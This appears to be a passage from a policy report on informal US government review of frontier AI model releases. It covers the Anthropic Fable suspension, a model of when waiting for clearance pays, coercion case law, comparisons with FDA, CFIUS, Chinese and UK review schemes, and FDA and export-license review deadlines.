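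The designation cannot keep a model from the public, and Anthropic kept releasing models while it was in force. It matters for testing because other developers saw what could happen to a company that refuses the government. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the fight warned the industry, and that developers know they could face "legal and financial backlash" if they release a model without the government's approval. But Anthropic had refused the Pentagon in its role as a supplier, and the government might respond differently to a company that declines a test of its commercial model.

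### Contracts and the Defense Production Act

The government needs no special power to stop buying from a company, and no company has a right to its business. It can end most contracts for its own convenience, paying for work already done, and the company can start losing business the day it gets notice. A company that loses a competition for a new contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office, which has 100 days to decide.

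A refusal can also help a competitor. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed a contract for classified defense work a day after the government acted against Anthropic. The threat of losing federal business is weak for a developer with few federal customers. It could grow if the government adopts contract terms it proposed in 2026. According to HSF Kramer, those terms would let agencies use the AI tools they buy however they choose.

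The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept orders for national defense and fill them ahead of others. Officials could use this authority to demand access to a model or to computing power, but it gives them no obvious way to delay a public launch. Another part of the act lets the government collect information from industry, and Biden's 2023 executive order used it to require developers to report their safety tests.

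A company usually has only days to accept or reject an order under the Defense Production Act. It can object that it does not supply what the order asks for, or go to court, but willful refusal is a crime. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on February 26 that the Pentagon had threatened to use the act to remove Claude's restrictions and to label the company a supply-chain risk. He called the threats contradictory because one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other treated it as a danger.

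Of these powers, only the is-informed letter can take a commercial model off the market within hours, so it is probably the main reason a developer would delay a launch.

### When waiting pays

A simple model shows how large the threat has to be. Suppose officials ask a developer to hold back a finished model, and let:

- R be the revenue the model would earn per day
- D be the days lost by waiting
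- S be the days a suspension would last
- p be the chance of a suspension if the company goes ahead

Waiting D days costs a company D × R, where R is its daily revenue. Going ahead costs p × S × R on average, where p is the chance of losing S days of revenue as a result. A company that cares only about this revenue waits if p × S × R > D × R, which simplifies to p > D / S. Daily revenue cancels out, so in this model it doesn't affect the company's choice.

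Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. If waiting means losing 30 days of revenue, the full length of the review in the executive order, a company should not wait to avoid a 19-day suspension, even a certain one. If it expects a suspension to last 90 days, waiting loses less revenue on average once the chance of a suspension exceeds a third. The table gives this threshold for several suspension lengths, with a 30-day wait and with a 13-day wait, which is how late GPT-5.6's broad launch came. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody outside the companies knows what they expected.

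| Expected suspension | Chance needed to justify a 30-day wait | Chance needed to justify a 13-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 19 days | Never justified | 68% |
| 45 days | 67% | 29% |
| 90 days | 33% | 14% |
| 180 days | 17% | 7% |

Uncertainty about the length of a suspension therefore matters as much as the chance of one, because even a small risk of a very long ban can change a company's decision. Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice," according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), and on June 12 nobody could have known that Fable would be back in 19 days. Suppose a company saw an 80% chance that a suspension would last 19 days and a 20% chance that it would last a year. The average suspension would be about 88 days, so a 30-day wait would mean less expected delay if the chance of being suspended at all were above 34%.

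Courts could reduce the threat of unlawful orders by lifting them quickly. If companies could count on a judge to do so within two weeks, none would wait 30 days to avoid such an order.

The model also assumes that waiting removes the risk of suspension, which Anthropic's experience puts in doubt. The company says it had approval for Fable and lost the AI model three days after launch. If clearance still leaves a 20% chance of a suspension of the same length, the threshold for a 30-day wait rises from 33% to 53% when S is 90. Officials who want companies to wait should therefore make their clearances reliable.

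This calculation leaves out several reasons to wait. Customers who have built a product on a model may leave for good if it is suspended, while customers who have never had it lose less from a late launch. A suspension can also frighten investors and put other government contracts at risk. A company with little cash might not survive 90 days without revenue, so it would wait even if going ahead had the lower average loss. The calculation also leaves out reasons to go ahead. A company that launches late can lose its lead over a competitor, and a company that is suspended can often keep selling its older models.

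There is some evidence that companies feared a suspension. Industry representatives were wary of even asking the White House to explain its policy, in case it imposed export controls on them, according to Politico reporting summarized in PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). An adviser who works with major AI labs said they seemed to be "walking on eggshells." This evidence is secondhand and partly anonymous, but it dates from late June, when OpenAI was holding back GPT-5.6.

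### Informal pressure in the courts

The Supreme Court has said in free speech cases that an official can coerce someone without issuing an order. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unfit for young readers. The commission reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions and that the police had the lists. One distributor stopped selling the books, and the publishers sued. The commission had no power to punish anyone, but the Court held that the distributor's compliance was not voluntary and that the scheme was unconstitutional censorship.

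For a developer, the most useful part of the ruling is that a request is not necessarily voluntary just because it is called voluntary. A developer's claim would be stronger than the one in that case on one point, because the Commerce Department can impose penalties itself.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that a New York insurance regulator had offered to be lenient about an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. It approved four factors for courts to consider: the official's wording and tone, whether the official had regulatory power, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

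Kessler's testimony would help a developer on at least two of these factors, regulatory power and consequences. The request to OpenAI is harder to judge because its wording is not public. *Vullo* leaves officials free to persuade and to enforce the law against real violations. A regulator who only explains a security concern and asks for time would probably be acting lawfully.

A lawsuit over government pressure can fail before a court decides whether the pressure was coercive, as happened in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). Two states and five social media users sued over federal pressure on platforms to remove posts, many of them about COVID-19. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that they had no standing to seek an injunction. The platforms had their own reasons to remove posts, and the plaintiffs had not shown that federal pressure caused the removals or was likely to harm them in future.

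A developer that received a request directly would have much less trouble establishing standing to sue than its customers would. A customer who wanted GPT-5.6 in June would have to show that OpenAI held it back because of the government, even though OpenAI also gave safety reasons of its own. Altman's statement that the company had planned an open launch would help. But the broad release came 13 days later, so a court would also ask whether a similar delay was likely to happen again.

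All three cases are about speech, which may be the greatest obstacle for a developer. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether a model's weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections anyway. A request prompted by a model's hacking skills also looks different from an attempt to suppress an opinion. A developer would have a better case if officials punished it for something it had said, because then it would not matter whether the model itself was speech. The California court found that the government had punished Anthropic in this way.

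Outside free speech law, a developer has fewer legal grounds for challenging a request. Courts usually review an agency's final decisions, not its requests, and Congress exempted export-control decisions from most of the usual rules for judicial review of agencies (statute text on GovInfo).

### Are agency threats ever justified?

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, defended informal pressure in *Agency Threats* (2011). He argued that warnings, private letters and public statements can work better than binding rules when an industry is changing quickly and regulators know little about it. A formal rule takes years and may lock in an early mistake, while an agency can easily revise or drop a threat. Wu preferred formal rules and decisions once the industry had settled down.

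Frontier AI fits his conditions well. In June officials knew little about how well Fable's safeguards would hold, and a rule written that month might already be out of date. Officials were also able to reverse the restriction in 18 days.

Jerry Brito argued in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* (2014) that threats let agencies escape the procedures and court review meant to limit their power. Lars Noah described a related problem in 1997, which he called administrative arm-twisting, in which an agency gets a concession it could not legally demand by threatening a penalty or withholding something a company needs. Anthropic's promises of staff and computing power for government testers may be an example, because export law gives the government no obvious power to require them. But Anthropic might have offered some of this anyway.

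Wu's case is strongest when a threat leads to a rule, and a rule was possible here. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could publish a temporary export classification listing the technical abilities that concern it, so that every developer would know the threshold. Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on model releases but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security." The voluntary framework was still secret in October. The longer officials rely on private requests after learning what they need to know, the less Wu's argument supports them.

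### What companies gain by joining

Large developers may cooperate more out of self-interest than fear. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that companies often join voluntary schemes for this reason, and that leading AI companies want the government's help in protecting their position. Developers are the only outside group that the order includes in designing the framework, and they also help choose the trusted partners. According to the essay, the largest companies may gain more from shaping officials' discretion than from a comprehensive law, as long as they are confident of their influence.

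The benefits of testing explain why companies would welcome the scheme better than they explain why companies would delay a launch. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to testing in 2024, when there was no comparable threat, so they must have seen some benefit in it. But those agreements left release decisions to the companies. In June OpenAI accepted a limited launch but objected publicly to the process, which suggests that it was not getting what it wanted.

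Fear of suspension and the benefits of joining can also work together. If a company values the testers' advice and the government's goodwill at ten days of revenue, a 30-day wait costs it a net 20 days of revenue. If it expects a suspension to last 90 days, it would wait when the chance of suspension exceeded 22%, compared with 33% without those benefits. We therefore can't tell from compliance alone how much fear influenced the decision. If Commerce publicly promised not to use export controls against a company merely for declining a review, and developers still waited for an answer before launching, the benefits of joining would be the better explanation.

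## What became of earlier voluntary reviews

Opponents of government approval often predict that a light review will become compulsory. Loesel cites China as proof, and Ropes & Gray expected informal pressure to make the White House framework compulsory too. Four other reviews show how this can happen or fail to happen. They are the reviews of genetically modified foods, of foreign investment and of Chinese AI services, and the British tests of AI models. Four cases chosen for their differences cannot show how often voluntary reviews become compulsory. Measuring that would require a full count of such schemes, including lapsed ones that few people remember.

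### Genetically modified foods

Unlike a new drug, food from a genetically modified plant can usually go on sale without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under a 1992 policy, the developer is responsible for the food's safety and can consult the FDA before marketing it. The FDA's *Guide On Consultation Procedures* (1997) binds neither the agency nor the public. The developer submits a summary of its safety data, and FDA scientists ask questions about it. Once they are satisfied, the agency writes that it has no further questions and that safety remains the developer's responsibility.

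Nearly all developers of genetically engineered plants consult the FDA. The agency assisted with 184 consultations between 1995 and 2019, about eight a year, according to Daily Intake's *FDA Encourages Participation in Voluntary Plant Biotechnology Consultation Program* (2019). One was with Calyxt, which had edited a soybean's genes to raise its oleic acid content. No statute created the consultation, so none sets a deadline for it, and a developer may start selling before it ends. Few developers have skipped the process, so there is little experience of what would happen to one that did.

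Legal uncertainty gives developers a good reason to consult the FDA. A new substance in food needs formal approval as an additive unless experts generally recognize it as safe. A developer that wrongly assumes its substance is exempt is selling an illegal product, and a consultation lets it learn the agency's view before going to market. FDA (2011) calls such cooperation a "prudent practice" for producers that use biotechnology.

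The law has hardly changed in three decades. In 2001 the FDA proposed requiring notice at least 120 days before marketing, but it never finalized the rule. In 2024 the agency kept consultation voluntary for genome-edited plants and added a simpler meeting for some of them, as Morrison Foerster's *New Plants, Old Frameworks* explains.

The consultation is nearly a requirement in practice, but it does not fully meet the four-part test for a de facto license. The FDA publishes its guidance and an inventory of completed consultations, so a newcomer can see what satisfied reviewers in earlier cases. The agency can act against a developer for selling unsafe food or an unapproved additive, but not just for skipping the consultation.

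### Foreign investment and the Ralls case

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, or CFIUS, is a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for risks to national security. Since 1988 the president has been able to block or undo such a purchase. Until 2018 reporting a deal to the committee was voluntary, but the committee could review unreported deals, even after they closed.

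In March 2012 Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon, near airspace that the US Navy used for training. Filing with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States was voluntary, and Ralls took the risk of not filing before it bought. It filed in June, after the committee had taken an interest, and officials soon ordered it to stop building. In September President Obama ordered it to sell the projects and remove what it had built.

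Ralls sued, and in 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the government had deprived the company of property without due process. The court said officials should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. It rejected the government's argument that Ralls had given up this protection by closing the deal without clearance, because the rules allowed parties to file afterward. But it did not review the president's judgment about national security, which the statute bars courts from reviewing. Under the ruling, a company that skipped the voluntary review kept its right to a fair procedure but could still lose what it had bought. The two sides settled in 2015.

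In 2018 Congress made filing with CFIUS mandatory for certain deals, mainly those involving sensitive technology or a substantial foreign government stake. The penalty for not filing can reach the value of the deal. Other filings remain voluntary, and many companies still make them. According to Pillsbury's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*, the committee received 140 declarations, its short form of filing, in 2025. The parties identified 51 of these as mandatory, up from 36 the year before. They did not identify the other 89, nearly two-thirds of the total, as mandatory.

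A clearance gives these companies legal protection, known as a safe harbor. In its annual report for 2025, CFIUS says that neither the committee nor the president will normally reopen a cleared deal unless the parties made a material misstatement or materially breached the conditions they had accepted. Fenwick's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* lists the risk of a later review among the reasons companies file.

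That risk seems modest. The committee investigated 90 unreported deals in 2025 and requested filings for nine, according to A&O Shearman's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*. But unwinding a finished purchase can be very expensive, so the reasoning from the model of when waiting is worthwhile applies here too.

Filing also takes a predictable amount of time. The committee has 30 days to respond to a declaration. A full notice gets a 45-day review, which the committee can follow with an investigation of up to 45 days, and the president then has 15 days to decide. In 2025 the committee cleared 67% of deals in the first stage. That figure excludes the more than 120 days when lapses in government funding stopped the clock.

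### China's registration of AI services

The published rules support Loesel's claim that China's registration requirement was light at first. Under regulations from 2022, providers of recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion had 10 working days after launching a service to register it. The 2023 rules for generative AI refer to that procedure and also require a security assessment. Registration was always mandatory, so the Chinese case is about whether a requirement to notify officials can become a requirement to get their permission.

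*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, draws on interviews in the spring of 2024 with Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the filing process. The lawyers said the original registration was still largely a formality, but officials had added a second, much harder filing for most chatbots and image generators open to the public. The company had to give provincial internet regulators test accounts before launch, and it might have to adjust the model several times until the regulators were satisfied. McLellan, Leung and Qu (2024) also describe a dual-track system, with one filing for algorithms and another for generative AI.

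Loesel is right about the outcome but not quite about how it happened. The registration stayed light, but regulators built a stricter process alongside it that the published rules did not spell out. "Practice started first," one lawyer told Bit Wise, and formal lawmaking might follow.

Scholars have disagreed about how strict the process is. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang 2024) reports lawyers' observation that many companies only had to register their security assessments with local officials and did not need a license. Matt Sheehan, who is also quoted in Bit Wise, concluded that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. The interviews support Sheehan's conclusion, at least for public chatbots, but they are not conclusive because the lawyers sometimes contradicted one another and the procedures kept changing.

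Regulators had accepted 190 models by August 2024. That May, the news outlet 36kr counted 305 Chinese models, of which about 45% had registered. Sixty of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have planned a public launch. If none of those had registered, the share among the rest was about 56%. It is hard to tell how many of the unregistered models were held up in the process, because the government publishes only successful filings and a company that fails can change its model and reapply, sometimes for a long time.

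Bit Wise suggests that some companies might avoid the wait by selling to businesses or launching abroad first. The regulators were struggling with the number of filings, and in August 2024 their head promised to streamline the process and reduce its cost to companies. A strict review can therefore become lighter later.

### Tests at Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since 2023 without deciding whether companies may release them. The institute's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* says that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a model's safety. By October 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

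The tests have still changed what companies release. Before OpenAI launched GPT-5, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that would have let users develop biological weapons. All of them were gone by the release, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. But the institute could not have stopped OpenAI from launching with the weaknesses in place.

In July 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told members of Parliament that Britain saw new models well before deployment but could not stop their release. In evidence for the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), he said access depended on "capability, not statute," meaning that companies shared their models because the institute was good at testing them.

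Two months later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organizations without giving it to the UK AI Security Institute, the first time it had skipped the institute's pre-release tests, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them, Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. On September 22 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The request reportedly covered these models too, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

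The White House reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph report summarized in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The institute got its access back 17 days after the request became public (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026).

This is good evidence that the British test had not become a license, since a leading developer released a model without it and Britain had no power to penalize the company. The episode also suggests how much an official's power matters. Anthropic had worked with both governments for years, and when their wishes conflicted, it appears to have followed the one that had taken its models offline in June. It may have had other reasons, such as being an American company with American government customers.

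The case for a law has since grown stronger because companies could easily skip the voluntary test. In November MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of a legal right to see models and of any power to halt their deployment. The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) recommends closing all ten. But in December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected mandatory testing because a British law could cut the country off from technology developed abroad, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

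### What separates the cases

| Review | Power over those who skip | Legal safety for those who take part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA plant consultation | Can act if the food is unsafe or contains an unapproved additive | No binding promise | Nearly all developers consult, and it is still voluntary |
| CFIUS | President can undo the deal | Cleared deals rarely reopened | Some filings mandatory since 2018 |
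| Chinese AI registration | Regulators can keep a service offline | Acceptance allows a public launch | Official tests before launch |
| UK AI Security Institute | None | None | A leading developer skipped it without penalty |

In the three cases other than Britain, the government had the power to punish later, but that power does not always lead to mandatory review. The FDA has had it throughout and still does not require consultation. The kind of power seems to matter more than whether it exists. A plant developer confident that its food is safe and its ingredients lawful has little to fear from skipping consultation with the FDA. Ralls could not be as confident, because the president's decision depended on a security judgment and partly on evidence Ralls could not see. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic put AI developers in a position closer to Ralls's.

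AI developers also lack the safe harbor that CFIUS offers. The June executive order does not protect a reviewed model from export controls, and the approval that Anthropic says it had did not protect Fable. A safe harbor would be fairer to companies that cooperate. It would also make launching without clearance look riskier by comparison, especially to investors and large customers, so it could push more companies into a review that was still formally voluntary.

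There is less evidence about customers. The FDA has promoted its consultations partly as a way to build public confidence, and food companies may prefer crops that have been through one. British buyers may at first have been somewhat reassured by the institute's tests, according to Raconteur's *What the UK’s AI Security Institute means for buyers, not builders*, but they still have to check AI products themselves. Insurers do not seem to have had a major role in any of the four cases. They could matter more for AI if they began to refuse coverage for untested models, because a developer might then need the test even without a threat from officials.

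The two reviews that became stricter changed in different ways. Congress openly tightened the CFIUS rules for defined kinds of deals, 30 years after it gave the president the power to block them. Chinese regulators added official tests within about two years of the first registration rules, and companies learned the details largely through practice. The June demand that models at the level of Mythos go through the administration was closer to the Chinese route, because no published rule required it. But Chinese regulators were adding to a binding duty to file, which American officials did not have. The tests also had different purposes, since lawyers believed the Chinese regulators were looking mainly for forbidden content, while the American officials were concerned with hacking.

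## Review deadlines for drugs, devices and exports

Officials who expect more blame for a harmful approval than for a slow one have a reason to keep studying a product. Another month of review may reveal a flaw, and an approval is hard to take back.

Suppose a product has a 2% chance of a hidden flaw that would do the public 1,000 units of harm, and each month of study halves that chance. Each month of delay does 4 units of harm. The first month of study cuts the expected harm from the flaw from 20 units to 10, and the second cuts it from 10 to 5, so both are worth the delay. A third month would save only 2.5 units, so the public does best with a decision after two months. A reviewer who feels all the blame for harm from the flaw but only a tenth of the harm from delay would continue for five months. A two-month deadline would correct this, but whoever set it would need to know how fast the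 risk was falling.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, openly takes credit for refusing licenses. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025 lists an end to "rubber-stamping" applications among the bureau's achievements. BIS granted 16 new licenses to companies on its list of restricted foreign parties in the last nine months of 2025, compared with more than 2,100 under President Biden. Caution may well be right for those companies, but licensing officers who read the list of achievements learn that their leadership approves of refusals.

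Pressure can also run the other way. Officials who review AI models, for example, also have to consider competition from China.

### The drug clock

In 1962 Congress told the FDA to decide on new drugs within 180 days unless the applicant agreed to more time. But in the late 1980s the median review took 29 months, according to BIO (2026), a trade association for biotechnology companies. Over 70% of new medicines reached foreign markets first.

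Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay user fees that fund the FDA, and in return the agency commits to goals for how quickly it reviews their applications. Congress has renewed the arrangement every five years, despite concerns about the agency's independence from the companies that pay it.

For a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review, a step called filing. It then has 10 months to act on a standard application, or six months for a priority one, which is usually for a drug that could significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition. The FDA has committed to meeting these deadlines for 90% of applications. Including the filing period, the company waits about 12 months for a standard review and about eight for a priority one. For a new version of a known ingredient, the 10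 or six months start when the application arrives.

The FDA usually keeps to this schedule. Its *Performance Report to Congress* on prescription drugs shows that it acted on time on 38 of 40 priority applications (95%) for new drugs and biological products received in fiscal year 2024. It also acted on time on 27 of 29 standard applications (93%), with four more still pending within their deadline. The FDA met all ten of its review goals for that year's applications, compared with eight of ten for the previous year's, according to its earlier report.

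The FDA can "act" on an application, and so meet its goal, either by approving it or by sending a complete response, a letter that lists the problems preventing approval. According to preliminary figures, it approved 68% of standard applications and 76% of priority applications from fiscal year 2024 in the first round of review.

A refusal can make the wait much longer than the FDA's review goal. Suppose the FDA turns down a standard application at the end of month 12 and the company spends four months fixing the problems. The FDA then has six more months to review a substantial resubmission. If it uses all six and approves the drug, the company will have waited 22 months, even though the FDA met both deadlines.

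The regulator can also extend the deadline by three months, typically because a company has submitted major new data during the review. Such extensions were one reason the median time to approval for standard applications rose to 15 months in fiscal year 2023. It has since returned to about 12 months, and the median for priority applications has stayed at about eight.

### Devices and "FDA days"

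Medical devices reach the American market by several routes. The 510(k) route, named after a section of the law, requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The De Novo route is for devices with no such equivalent that general or special controls can make reasonably safe. Premarket approval, the most demanding route, covers the riskiest devices.

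The FDA measures these reviews in "FDA days," the calendar days on which it has an acceptable file under review. The count stops while a company answers a formal letter about gaps in its file, but not while it answers informal questions. The table uses figures from the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* on medical devices for files received in fiscal year 2024.

| Route | Goal | Share that must meet it | Share that met it |
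|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 90 FDA days | 95% | 99% |
| De Novo | 150 FDA days | 70% | 99% |
| Premarket approval, no advisory committee | 180 FDA days | 90% | 98%, with nine files pending |
| Premarket approval, with an advisory committee | 320 FDA days | 90% | Too few files to calculate |

The gap between FDA days and calendar days can be large. Suppose a company submits a 510(k) file, and on day 60 the FDA sends a formal letter of questions, which stops the clock. The company answers on day 130, and the FDA decides on day 150. The FDA used 80 FDA days, 60 before the letter and 20 after the answer, so it met its 90-day goal even though the company waited 150 days. By sending the letter on day 60, the FDA also just met its separate goal of raising any substantive problems within 60 calendar days.

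Because of this gap, the FDA and device companies also share a goal for the average total time to a decision, including the company's own time. For 510(k) files from fiscal year 2024, the goal was 124 days and the result was 139, up from 127 the year before. Even if every review had used all 90 FDA days, the average file would have spent about 49 days with the clock stopped. Premarket approvals from fiscal year 2023 averaged 302 days against a goal of 290.

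The totals don't show who caused the delay. A company may have submitted a poor file, or the FDA may have sent a vague letter that took weeks to answer. A reviewer who is running out of time has a reason to send a letter. FDA's *MDUFA Performance Goals and Procedures, Fiscal Years 2028 Through 2032*, the draft of the next device agreement, contains two protections against letters sent to gain time. A supervisor must check that each problem in the letter bears on safety and effectiveness. In premarket approval, reviewers can raise further problems only if these arise from the company's answer or are important new issues that the first letter did not adequately address.

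### Ninety days for an export license

The deadline for export license decisions comes from an executive order, as the AI framework does. In December 1995, *Administration of Export Controls* (Clinton, 1995) ordered officials to resolve every license application within 90 calendar days or refer it to the president. The current regulation, reproduced in BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, divides the time among the agencies involved. The steps after the first two apply only if the agencies disagree.

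| Step | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS checks the application and refers it to other agencies | 9 | 9 |
| The other agencies make recommendations | 30 | 39 |
| The chair of an interagency committee settles any disagreement | 14 | 53 |
| An agency may appeal | 5 | 58 |
| A committee of more senior officials votes | 11 | 69 |
| An agency may appeal | 5 | 74 |
| A board chaired by the commerce secretary decides | 11 | 85 |
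| An agency may appeal to the president | 5 | 90 |

The steps add up to exactly 90 days, so even a dispute that goes to the president should fit within that time. If an agency sends no reasoned recommendation within its 30 days, the regulation treats it as having no objection to BIS's decision, so the Pentagon or the State Department can't block a license by ignoring the application.

If BIS itself has not answered after 90 days, the exporter still has no license. The president has no deadline for deciding the cases that reach him.

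The 90 days exclude some time, mainly delays the applicant has agreed to, time the applicant spends supplying information, checks on a foreign buyer, and consultations with other governments. BIS carried out only 54 pre-license checks on buyers in fiscal year 2025 and processed about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025, so those checks can explain few of the long waits.

Clinton's order gave exporters no right to sue over a missed deadline. BIS calls the 90 days a "statutory benchmark," but the passage on the order in the 2018 export-control law, as published by GovInfo, expresses only the nonbinding "sense of Congress" that licensing should be consistent with the order.

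### The export backlog

The official average time to process an export license was 38 days in fiscal year 2023, 60 days in 2024 and 62 days in 2025, so nearly all of the slowdown had happened by the end of 2024. Critics such as the Senate Banking Committee (2026), in a letter to BIS, compare the 2023 and 2025 figures and blame the current leadership. BIS points to the 43-day government shutdown in late 2025.

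The averages probably leave out much of what went wrong afterward, because they cover only applications that BIS has finished processing. Suppose an office decides 90 applications in 40 days each and holds another ten for a year before deciding them. Its average is 40 days until it decides those ten, then rises to about 73 days.

BIS put export license applications on hold in February 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025). The agency hoped to return to normal as political appointees arrived. Nearly a year later, Timura and Toussaint (2026) wrote in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* that processing times had reached their highest level in more than 30 years. In the first half of 2025, members of a semiconductor trade group waited an average of 76 days for licenses to send chips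 even to close allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

The longest waits appear in CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey of 31 technology exporters from early 2026. Of those who answered the question, 56% reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and only 22% reported averages within the 90-day limit. The survey reached companies through trade associations that want faster licensing, and companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond. About two-thirds of respondents were in the semiconductor industry, whose exports attract unusual scrutiny. The results are good evidence that some companies waited far too long, but weak evidence of how long the typical applicant waits.

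Staff losses explain part of the backlog. The Senate Banking Committee's letter says the Commerce Department has lost roughly 20% of its staff. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) also links slower licensing to staff turnover and the shutdown.

Some of the delay looks deliberate. Several companies told CSIS that applications for China seemed to stop at the final approval stage while BIS's leaders worked out their policy. Companies that named China as a main market reported a median review time of 210 days, compared with 135 days for the others, though only 27 companies supplied these figures. Hiring more staff would not shorten delays that the leadership has chosen to impose.

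The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) found that only 30% of surveyed companies thought BIS followed its own procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent. The figure for other export control agencies was 47%.

In April 2026 a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced a bill that would direct BIS to decide applications within 90 days, report more to Congress and undergo an audit, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*. An amendment from Meeks (2026) would require BIS to disclose how many applications had been pending for at least 90 days, and why, which would show how many such cases are missing from the average.

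BIS would handle any license the Commerce Department required for an AI model, so developers who applied would face this backlog. Anthropic would have joined the queue if it had answered the June letter with an application. Instead, private talks ended the restriction in less than a third of the average processing time.

### What deadlines do to decisions

The fall in drug review times after 1992 is the best evidence that deadlines can work. The median fell from 29 months in the late 1980s to about 12 months for standard applications and eight for priority ones. But user fees, which paid for more reviewers, were introduced at the same time as the new goals, so it is hard to say how much the goals alone shortened reviews. The 180-day limit of 1962 suggests that a deadline has little effect without enough staff to meet it.

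Review times were already falling before the law passed. Berndt and colleagues (2005) allowed for that trend in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts (PDUFA) on the FDA Approval Process* and still found a substantial further drop. They found no statistically significant change in the share of drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that FDA approvals clustered in the weeks before a deadline. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. Their odds of a safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. The interval is wide because few drugs leave the market for safety reasons.

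FDA staff replied in the same journal that the study's data contained errors and that the agency's own figures did not support a significant link. Carpenter and his coauthors corrected their data and stood by their main conclusion. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter and other colleagues, again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems. It suggested that deadlines may cut short the discussion at the end of a review, when officials weigh outside experts' advice and decide what to tell doctors about risks.

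Another possible explanation is that difficult applications take longest, so many would reach the deadline even if nobody rushed, and difficult drugs may also be riskier. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) provides evidence against this. It found that approvals in several countries surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and that drugs approved at those times have more serious side effects. The calendar is unlikely to affect how dangerous a drug is, so these results fit rushing better. They also suggest that officials rush to meet informal targets, which would exist without any user-fee law.

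These findings are compatible with those of Berndt and colleagues, because deadlines could make some decisions worse while extra reviewers made others better, leaving the overall withdrawal rate about the same. The evidence supports keeping deadlines but letting reviewers extend them, with a stated reason, when a serious question comes up late.

Deadlines have done less to shorten the total wait for devices. Under the agreement that ended in 2017, 510(k) decisions took roughly 124 days in total and premarket approvals 385, according to FDAnews' *New Details Emerge on MDUFA IV Reauthorization Commitments*. Premarket approvals have become much faster since then, but the 510(k) average has risen to 139 days in the latest figures. The FDA still almost always meets its 90-day goal for 510(k) decisions, because that goal applies only to its own reviewers.

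The FDA and BIS both have written deadlines, but the FDA has more to lose by missing them. It must explain its missed goals in public every year, and it needs Congress and industry to support the next round of fees. Under the current device agreement, it can also collect more money if it meets certain goals. BIS charges exporters no application fee, and the average review time it reports leaves out pending applications. These differences, along with political disputes over exports to China, probably explain much of why the two agencies treat their deadlines differently.

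### The next user-fee agreements

The drug and device agreements both expire on September 30, 2027, and Congress must pass a new law to continue the fees. The FDA published its proposed drug agreement in August 2026 and took public comments until October 16. The agency must send a final version to Congress by January 15, 2027, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026).

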